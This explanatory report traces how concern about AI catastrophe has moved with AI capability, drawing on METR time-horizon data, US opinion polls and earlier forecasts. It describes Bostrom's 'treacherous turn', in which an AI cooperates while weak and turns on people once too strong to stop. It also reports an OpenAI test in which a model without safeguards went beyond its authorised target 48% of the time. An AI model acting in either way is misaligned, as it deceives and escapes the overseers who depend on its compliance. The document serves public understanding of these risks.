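# How concern about AI risk has changed as AI has improved, and what has limited calls to pause

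## What counts as concern about AI, and how are concern and capability measured?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. In arguments over whether to pause AI development, the phrase mostly refers to the largest harms, such as human extinction or people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about these harms long before any program could hold a decent conversation, and sceptics could reply that the machines in question did not exist. AI has improved very fast since late 2022, so it is now possible to check whether people grew more worried as it improved, and whether their worry slowed its development. Both checks need definitions, because "concern about AI" covers several things that do not rise and fall together.

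### Worry, support and action

People can worry about AI without wanting to slow it down, and can want to slow it down without ever voting on the issue. Worry is a belief or feeling about what AI might do. Support for slowing AI is a view about policy that also depends on whether a slowdown would work, what people would give up, and who would pull ahead in the meantime. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely may still oppose a pause because she expects a less careful rival to take the lead, while someone who has never thought about extinction may favour one because of their electricity bill.

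Whether people act on their concern about AI by voting, donating or calling their representative depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country or to rank a list of issues. A voter can be frightened of AI but still vote based on food prices because they matter more to her.

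What people worry about matters as much as how much they worry. Many people who say they are concerned about AI are thinking of jobs, misinformation or privacy, and a general question cannot distinguish them from people who fear losing control of AI. The polling company Ipsos, for instance, asks people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from the university's AI institute, includes Ipsos results showing that nervousness and the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks both rose between 2024 and 2025. Nervousness is therefore not simply the opposite of enthusiasm, and neither can be used to infer much about concern over extinction.

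The different worries also call for different remedies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei discusses loss of control under public safety, where he wants compulsory testing of the most capable models, and job loss under economics, where he wants wage insurance and perhaps long-term income support. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and wrote the essay to promote its legislative proposals, but the division is sensible regardless. He also suspects that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. If he is right, some opposition that looks like action on AI risk stems from that anxiety instead.

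### How to read a poll trend

A single poll cannot show that people have become more worried about AI. If 60% of adults say today that AI worries them, that share may have risen sharply since 2022 or may always have been that high. Measuring change requires asking the same question over many years, and such data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, which relies on two series that the polling firm YouGov updates twice a year. One of them tracks whether working Americans worry about automation of their own jobs and goes back to January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. That series is useful, but it covers worry about jobs, not about losing control of AI.

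Measuring how concern changes over time requires asking the same question each time. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 11% of people thought AI was very likely to replace their current job within five years, while 22% thought it was very likely to change how they did that job. Comparing one year's answers about change with the next year's answers about replacement could make worry appear to halve even if opinions had stayed the same.

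The population surveyed also has to stay the same. Working adults, all adults and registered voters are different groups, and an average across countries depends on which countries are included. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025, but its list of countries has changed since 2022. Concern in India rose by 14 points in one year while the global figure barely moved, so adding or dropping a country or two could shift the average even if nobody changed their mind. Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem, because the field has grown so quickly that a later survey reaches many people who were not yet researchers at the time of the earlier one.

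Polls are also subject to sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population it comes from. For a random sample of *n* people and a true share *p*, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, that is roughly 3 points either way. The margin on the *difference* between two such polls is √2 times larger, or a little over 4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% could easily be noise. The formula also tends to understate the error, because it assumes a random sample and most online panels are not one. With a sample as large as Ipsos's, sampling error is under a point and the other problems matter more. Stanford HAI put the 2025 rise in global nervousness at two points in one passage and three in another, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

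Several survey waves moving in the same direction are better evidence of a trend than one large jump. But even a solid trend shows only the net change in opinion. If a tenth of the public became alarmed and another tenth calmed down, repeated polls of fresh samples would show no change. Only a panel that re-interviews the same people would detect those shifts. A rise in concern after a new model is released also doesn't show that the model caused it, because news coverage, layoffs and election campaigns happen at the same time.

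### What AI could do, and when

AI has improved in fairly few steps that the public could notice. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. During 2025 companies began to sell agents that worked, meaning systems that write and run code, use a browser and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, and Amodei treats its hacking ability as the moment when AI's power and dangers became undeniable. Latent.Space (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI launched the model of that name on 3 September. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed by November.

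Ordinary test scores are a poor way to compare models across so many years, because models eventually get near-perfect scores, which leave little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Which model is best can also depend on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 on a combined index of many tests, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but ranks Fable ahead on software engineering.

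METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the ceiling by measuring capability in human time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

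The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

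*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *a* reflects the model's general strength, and *b* reflects how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when *a* = *b* log *t*, so the 50% horizon is e^(*a*/*b*). *a* and *b* also determine the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also cannot necessarily do every two-hour job. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is more like a new hire or freelancer than someone who already knows the project.

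METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used an enlarged set of 228 tasks, estimated GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes. By 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, described guessing in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with an error range so wide that Cotra did not take the number literally. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR regards anything above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

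METR added longer tasks and published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the latest time horizon is about one human working week, for recent models including GPT-6 Astra, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

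| Date | Step | 50% time horizon (95% range) | Source for the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | no estimate on the enlarged task set | METR |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | METR |
| April 2025 | o3, an OpenAI model of the first year of working agents | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | METR |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours (2.8 to 12) | METR |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
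| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | Metavert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Faisal |

The slope of this trend is more reliable than any single entry. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty is greater for the newest tasks, since most of their human times are estimates. The same multiple can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than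 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early increase after GPT-4 was therefore probably easier to achieve than it looks.

A bigger doubt is how far the measure applies to ordinary work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies train their models heavily on that kind of task. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on that exercise, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

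Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes furthest in criticizing METR's chart. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, Naam calculated that estimates extrapolated from the chart, at 80% success, were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The exact ratios are shaky because they compare tidy test problems with whatever employees asked for, some of which may have been impossible, but a gap of that size is still hard to explain away. In a note METR (2026) published on the measure's limits, one of its designers warned that people overstate its precision and draw conclusions it cannot support. The chart is a decent record of how fast AI has improved at checkable technical work. It does not measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out,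 although people on every side of the argument cite it as if it did.

### Two kinds of sceptic

In this debate, a sceptic is someone who doubts that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Some sceptics think that dangerously capable AI is far off. Others think it may come soon but that people will be able to control it. Many believe both that it is far off and that it will be controllable, and it matters a good deal which belief is the main reason for their doubt.

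Better AI is direct evidence against the first view. Amodei recalls that a few years ago, AI looked like the latest consumer app to anyone judging it by what it could do, and it was hard to convince policymakers that it needed special treatment. People who reasoned that way ought to change their minds as AI improves. Forecasters who were never sceptics have also revised their views. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The most bullish of them had given even odds that AI would replace a company's best human researchers before 2029. By November they all expected it during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. But someone persuaded by Naam can accept every number on METR's chart and still think that AI is a long way from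 doing a researcher's job.

Gains in capability do much less to challenge the second view, because a model's ability to finish a week's work is little evidence of whether it will do as it is told. Tests of new models are also sometimes reassuring. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but a sceptic of the second kind could reasonably count the result as support for their view. Capability affects control indirectly, by increasing the damage a disobedient system could do and making its work harder for people to check. Evidence of misbehaviour would challenge this sceptic directly, especially a warning shot, which is a limited but visible harm or near miss that makes the larger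 danger credible.

### Pause and slowdown

A pause is a halt to training or releasing AI above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A slowdown, which some people call "pacing", is a deliberate reduction in the rate of improvement. Suppose the best models can do a 40-hour task today and, following METR's trend, the length of task they can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months. In a year it would reach about 400 hours. It would reach only about 127 hours after a complete six-month pause and six months at the old pace, or after a year of progress at half speed. The pause would provide six months in which nothing new appears, which safety researchers or legislators might need, while the slowdown would never require anyone to stop.

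A real pause would hold back AI progress less than this. If a company stops training large models but keeps buying chips and improving its methods, it can make up much of the lost progress when it resumes. If it keeps training models but stops releasing them, its internal models can keep improving out of public view. If a pause lasts until a condition is met, someone also has to decide when that has happened, which is difficult when the best available measure has error bars of a factor of two or more.

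Supporting regulation is different from supporting a pause. Amodei proposes that outside experts test the most capable models and that the government be able to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. Such a rule might delay a particular model for months, but it wouldn't limit the overall pace of development, and a model that passed could be released immediately. People who favour the rule may not favour a pause, but a loosely worded poll can easily count them as if they did.

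## What did people expect to happen to concern as AI improved?

For years, people who worried about AI risk disagreed about whether everyone else would come to share their worry. Some expected alarm to grow as AI improved, or after it caused visible harm. Others thought no event would settle the argument, and a few thought people would relax as the technology proved useful. Most of these predictions date from before ChatGPT. They were mainly about researchers and governments, so applying them to opinion polls takes some interpretation.

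### Rising alarm

In *Elites and AI* (June 2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected opinions on how the powerful would handle advanced AI. They include an early and fairly explicit prediction from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He expected it to become "fairly clear some time in advance, perhaps years" that AI able to compete with people across the board was coming. At that point, he predicted, "governments and researchers become more concerned with social impacts and safety issues".

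In making this prediction, Christiano assumed that each problem in controlling AI would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, so people would get practice. He also assumed that badly controlled AI would be bad for business, which would give companies a reason to fix it. The cryptographer Wei Dai, whom Muehlhauser also quoted, was much gloomier about whether rising concern would help. Dai thought there might be a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites to slow down AI progress", but that it would probably come too late to matter.

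Muehlhauser set out the reasoning for the hopeful view in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), crediting its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. AI would probably give visible warning, because performance in fields like speech and vision tends to improve smoothly. Elites would probably act on the warning, as they had with asteroids, and they would have stronger selfish reasons for caution than they do with climate change. Muehlhauser did not find this very comforting, because elites often do nothing despite plenty of warning and their safety measures might not be enough. He also saw a better than 10% chance that no visible signals would come first, which is his only doubt here about whether concern would rise at all.

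By 2020 this expectation had become one of the main reasons some safety researchers were optimistic. In a newsletter that year, Rohin Shah summarised interviews that the research group AI Impacts had conducted with four people, including himself, Christiano and the AI researcher Adam Gleave. Shah wrote that much of his optimism came from expecting "warning signs that the ML [machine learning] community won't ignore". Christiano thought the argument for AI risk was not yet very compelling, and that people would take it more seriously if it became so. Gleave thought researchers were neglecting safety because working on it seemed premature. If Shah, Christiano and Gleave were right, better evidence should have changed researchers' behaviour.

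Shah's optimism depended heavily on AI improving gradually. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. If AI suddenly jumped far beyond human ability, he put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, though he was much less confident in that number. A sudden jump would leave little time between the first worrying failures and the fatal ones.

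Christiano had become less hopeful by June 2022. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he wrote that there probably wouldn't be a strong consensus about catastrophically risky AI until AI already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new, very high-stakes problem, but COVID lowered his confidence. He no longer trusted commercial pressure to solve the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, since companies could probably build valuable products without solving it. He also noticed that even people thinking about AI accidents drifted towards risks that sounded "more realistic and less sci fi". If that continued, polls could show plenty of new worry about AI, but little of it about losing control of AI.

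From a safety researcher's point of view, powerful people might also become alarmed about the wrong thing. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American and Chinese governments would "wake up" within a few years. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected them to respond by devoting massive resources to winning. If so, more official attention to AI would speed up its development.

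### Warning shots

Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, doubted that a warning shot would change minds much if steady progress had not. He thought COVID had been a test of this, and that governments had failed it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he said that in early 2021 he had advised people to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Governments fund much of this research and few people profit from it, so restricting it should be far easier than restricting AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it. Soares judged that even after millions of deaths, the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

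COVID is only one case, and an imperfect comparison, because scientists disagreed about whether research had anything to do with its origin. Someone could be terrified of the virus and still see no reason to close a laboratory. Commenters on Soares's post pointed to threats that governments did act on, including the Y2K computer bug, the September 11 attacks and asteroids. One suggested that the response depends on factors such as whether the harm is sudden, whether it could affect decision-makers personally, and whether a policy is ready to adopt. Another thought a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down without any new law.

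Soares mostly discusses what governments would do and says little about whether a warning shot would make people worry. One commenter cited a more relevant prediction market, which at the time gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. People could easily disagree about what counts as "more seriously".

### No fire alarm

In 2017, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there is no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. He was replying to people who said it was too early to work on AI safety, who he thought were waiting for a signal that would never come.

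The argument starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. In five of the groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, someone would have done so in about 98% of such groups (1 − 0.25³), rather than in three of the eight.

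Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and takes everyone else's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false, but it makes leaving socially acceptable because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

He gave several reasons why AI would have no equivalent:

- **Experts often can't tell that a breakthrough is close.** Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less.
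- **Researchers judge the future by today's tools.** Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier. But companies pay researchers to do whatever is still hard, so the work never starts to feel easy.
- **Confident forecasts have little behind them.** Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. There was a silence, followed by two tentative answers. He also cited a survey in which researchers put even odds on full automation 121 years away when asked about occupations, but 44 years away when asked about tasks.
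- **People can always explain a milestone away.** A success may show that AI has become more general, or only that the task was easier than it looked.

Some of this evidence is weak. People remember Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, and two such cases can't show how often experts miss what is coming. The survey gap may exist because the respondents who gave the 121-year answer first estimated dates for several individual jobs, which could have pushed their final date later. The broader point about forecasts is stronger. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If breakthroughs work anything like that, a sensible forecaster could keep saying "decades" right up until one happens.

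Yudkowsky also doubted that people who kept putting the problem off would respond well to any later sign. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had observed that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. Yudkowsky used this comparison to argue that a society that could ignore thirty years' notice would probably also respond badly to five years' notice.

He therefore expected that even two years before AGI, there would be no sign of its approach that everyone accepted. He thought it might become respectable to say that AGI was fairly near, but prominent researchers would still call the worry foolish. Any public panic would be coincidental, perhaps set off by a film, and about relatively trivial dangers. A rise in public concern therefore would not refute him. He would be wrong if some event short of AGI led nearly all experts to agree that the danger was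 real and made it easy to act. His prediction is harder to test than it sounds because it is compatible with many possible histories.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky that there would be no alarm but replied that he was being unfair to the panel. He argued that to answer the question well, the panellists had to decide what "very confident" meant and then search through a huge number of possible feats. They had little to gain from answering and could easily embarrass themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was in the room and might have set his staff to work on whatever they named. Mowshowitz took the silence as a sign that people were thinking.

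He also argued that someone can reasonably hold a long-range view without making two-year predictions. A person might expect machine learning to master many tasks and still believe that AGI requires something else, in which case an impressive new result should barely change their mind. This position is consistent, but it can be hard for others to tell it from one that no evidence could change. Mowshowitz did agree that incentives distort what experts say. A researcher who wrongly predicts AGI soon looks foolish, while one who is right gets little credit because by then nobody cares. Experts might therefore reveal a change of mind in anonymous surveys before they do so in public.

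Grace (2021), who leads AI Impacts, questioned the fire-alarm comparison. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing as well. Grace thought people usually escape danger because evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people are willing to look silly early. Fear of embarrassment slows this but doesn't stop it. Her account predicts that concern will rise gradually, though probably more slowly than it should. It is easier to test than Yudkowsky's because it specifies which way concern will move.

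### Reassurance from AI that works

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how better AI could make people less worried. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Some people call for tighter regulation, and others for smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. As the systems get smarter, accidents become rarer, and people draw the general lesson that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

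Bostrom described a scenario in which anyone still warning of catastrophe faces many obstacles by the time researchers are close to general machine intelligence. Earlier alarmists have repeatedly been wrong, and the safety data contradict the warnings. Large industries and many scientific careers depend on continuing the work. Researchers are excited about the new system, which has behaved perfectly in tests, so they release it, and it turns on them. In this "treacherous turn", as Bostrom called it, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is too strong to stop.

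Bostrom presented this scenario as a possibility and gave it no probability. It claims both that people may relax because AI works well and that they may be wrong to relax. Polls can test only the first claim, because falling concern would fit equally well with AI really becoming safer. Unusually for warning shots, the early accidents in his scenario increase demand for more capable AI.

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson suggested that concern could also fall through a "crying wolf" effect. He said AI safety had thousands of "fans" who would give a cruder message than the researchers and confidently predict doom. When the predicted disasters didn't happen, people would learn to ignore arguments about AI risk. This effect doesn't depend on AI working especially well.

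Concern could also stay flat because people tend to stop calling something intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit AI enthusiasts have long criticized as moving the goalposts. Yudkowsky thought the habit was partly reasonable, because the first impressive tasks that machines master are likely to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it mostly showed that a computer could play superb chess without much general ability. But people can dismiss every later success in the same way, even when it does reflect general ability.

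### How to tell the predictions apart

Several of these predictions could be true at once. The public might grow more worried while experts remain split, or an accident might alarm researchers but not voters. If a prediction applies mainly to one of the two kinds of sceptic, the last column of the table shows which one.

| Prediction | Who made it | Opinion polls | Researcher surveys | Individual sceptics |
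|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern rises as AI visibly improves | Christiano in *Elites and AI*; Gleave and Shah | Worry about AI risk rises over several survey waves | More researchers take catastrophe seriously and give safety priority | Those who thought dangerous AI was far off become worried |
| A warning shot raises concern | Shah; Soares doubted that governments would respond | Worry jumps after a visible incident and stays higher | Worry jumps after the incident | Those who trusted human control change their minds and cite the incident |
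| Concern ratchets up without an alarm | Grace | Worry rises slowly with no clear turning point | Worry rises slowly and lags behind the evidence | A few speak up early and others follow |
| No event produces agreement | Yudkowsky; Mowshowitz agreed, and so, largely, did Christiano by 2022 | Worry may move, but not in step with how close AGI is | Wide disagreement persists even if forecasts shorten | Prominent sceptics explain away each new result |
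| AI that works well reassures people | Bostrom | Worry falls as AI becomes more reliable | Confidence in control grows | They cite AI's good record against those who warned |
| Failed predictions of doom discredit the warnings | Hanson, in an interview that Shah summarised | Worry falls as predicted disasters fail to happen | Interest in arguments about catastrophe fades | They cite past false alarms |
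| Each achievement soon stops seeming impressive | Yudkowsky, discussing an old complaint among AI enthusiasts | Any rise after a new model fades quickly | Forecasts barely move after a milestone | They decide that the task never needed intelligence |

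## Has the public grown more worried as AI has improved?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were before ChatGPT, but in the main annual poll, the whole increase came between 2022 and 2023. Since then, AI has gone from failing at most tasks that take a person more than a few minutes to completing some that take a week, and the share of worried Americans has barely changed. Other polls show worry dipping around 2024 and recovering by 2026. But adults under 30 and liberals have become much more worried, while people in their fifties and early sixties have become less worried.

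### What the repeated polls found

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest answers, from 3,488 adults in June 2026. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

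The polling company Gallup and Bentley University ask more bluntly whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose almost back to 40% within a year.

In telephone polls, Quinnipiac University asks whether AI does more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and was 53% that September (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

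Only one of the long-running survey series asks about human extinction. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November found 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported that the share had dropped to 36% by late 2024. YouGov (2025) then found it rising again, and YouGov (2026) measured 45% at the start of April 2026.

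Two other series have narrower uses. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two surveys a few months apart, mostly of the same people. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) goes back to 2020, further than Pew. Its respondents had to choose between AI as a source of improvements to their lives and AI as a risk to their quality of life through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data.

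| Source | Answer counted as worry | US adults asked | Share at each wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 3,488 in 2026 | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | National sample | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 1,397 in March 2026 | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
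| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 1,330, then 1,320 | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 20,810 at first, then 1,000 to 2,000 | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (spring 2026) |
| Research!America | AI is a significant risk to my quality of life | National sample | About 33% (2020), 49% (2026) |

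### Why the polls seem to disagree

American worry about AI has risen by 16 points, fallen slightly or stayed the same, depending on which of these polls one uses. The results differ mostly because the series begin at different times. Pew and Research!America started before ChatGPT, so their figures include the jump in worry, while Gallup's comparison starts after it, in 2023. Quinnipiac started in April 2025, near the bottom of the dip in Gallup's and YouGov's results, so it was almost certain to find a rise.

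The polls conflict much less when compared over the same years. Three polls with very different questions changed by at most a point between 2023 and 2026: Pew's share was 52% in both years, Gallup's went from 40% to 39%, and YouGov's went from 46% to 45%. But over the past year or so, Gallup and Quinnipiac both found large increases.

The dip is probably real. Allowing for weighting, YouGov's polls of about 1,100 people each have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the margin for a change between two polls is a little over 5. The fall from 46% to 36% and the recovery to 45% are both well outside that. The dip hardly showed in Pew's results, perhaps because people whose worry eases a little can still be more concerned than excited.

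The answers a poll offers substantially affect how much worry it finds. In 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, and 55% of its respondents chose "more harm". The lack of a middle option may also exaggerate changes in opinion. When Quinnipiac's "more harm" figure rose by 11 points, "more good" fell by 4. The other 7 points came from a drop in the share of people with no opinion, so much of the apparent rise in worry reflected people forming an opinion.

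YouGov's extinction question is the hardest to interpret, because people may be "concerned" about extinction if they think it likely, or if they think it would be terrible however unlikely it is. In a follow-up poll in April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were also at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that people readily say yes to this kind of question.

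The answers are also logically inconsistent. In that same poll, 46% were concerned about human extinction from AI but only 43% about extinction from any cause, which includes AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* later reported that 41% were concerned about extinction caused by "a technology". People seem to worry more when a question names a specific threat. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, well below YouGov's figure for concern. Changes in the answers to an identical question are still informative, and this section is about those changes.

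### Worry compared with capability

Pew's series allows the longest comparison between public concern and AI capability. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when most people first encountered ChatGPT, and has had no net change since. METR put GPT-4's 50% time horizon at about three and a half minutes in March 2023, and estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, three years later, start at 16 hours. That is roughly 270 times longer, or eight doublings. If concern had risen by one point per doubling, the share would have reached about 60% by June 2026. Sampling error on the change is around 3 points, so the true increase was probably less than half a point per doubling.

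The Annenberg surveys were conducted before and after the release of Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had so struck Amodei. The first ended on 20 March 2026 and the second began on 16 June. Between them, the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also tracked the 1,241 people who answered both times, and their average answer hardly changed. Their answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.64, so some individuals changed their answers, but there was no overall shift towards alarm.

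Among the same people, opposition to new data centres in their own area did rise in those four months, from 49% to 61%. The survey could evidently detect a change in opinion.

This fits poorly with Christiano's 2013 expectation that people would become more concerned as powerful AI came visibly closer. But that expectation depends on people seeing the progress, and most of the recent improvement has been in work that few people watch. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI was better or worse than people at various tasks. The share saying "worse" fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice, and most of those who moved now think AI is about as good as a person, not better. In spring 2026 YouGov found that only 34% of Americans thought AI was better than professionals at creating software. However, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University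 Poll in March that AI was moving faster than they had expected. So the public has noticed some progress, but its view of what AI can do has changed much more slowly than AI's actual abilities.

A second objection is that Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become much more worried since then without changing the result. YouGov's question does measure strength of concern, at least about extinction, and there is little sign that it has grown. The share who were very concerned was 19% in April 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026.

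The decline in worry between 2023 and early 2025 fits Bostrom's suggestion that AI that works well would reassure people. It fits Hanson's "crying wolf" effect equally well, since there were many warnings in 2023 and no catastrophe followed. Neither explains why worry then rose again while AI kept improving and there was still no catastrophe.

### Age and jobs

Pew's total has been flat since 2023 because different age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. It changed by 3 points or less in the other two groups. The next table gives all of McClain and Park's figures by age, and the share who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years.

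| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
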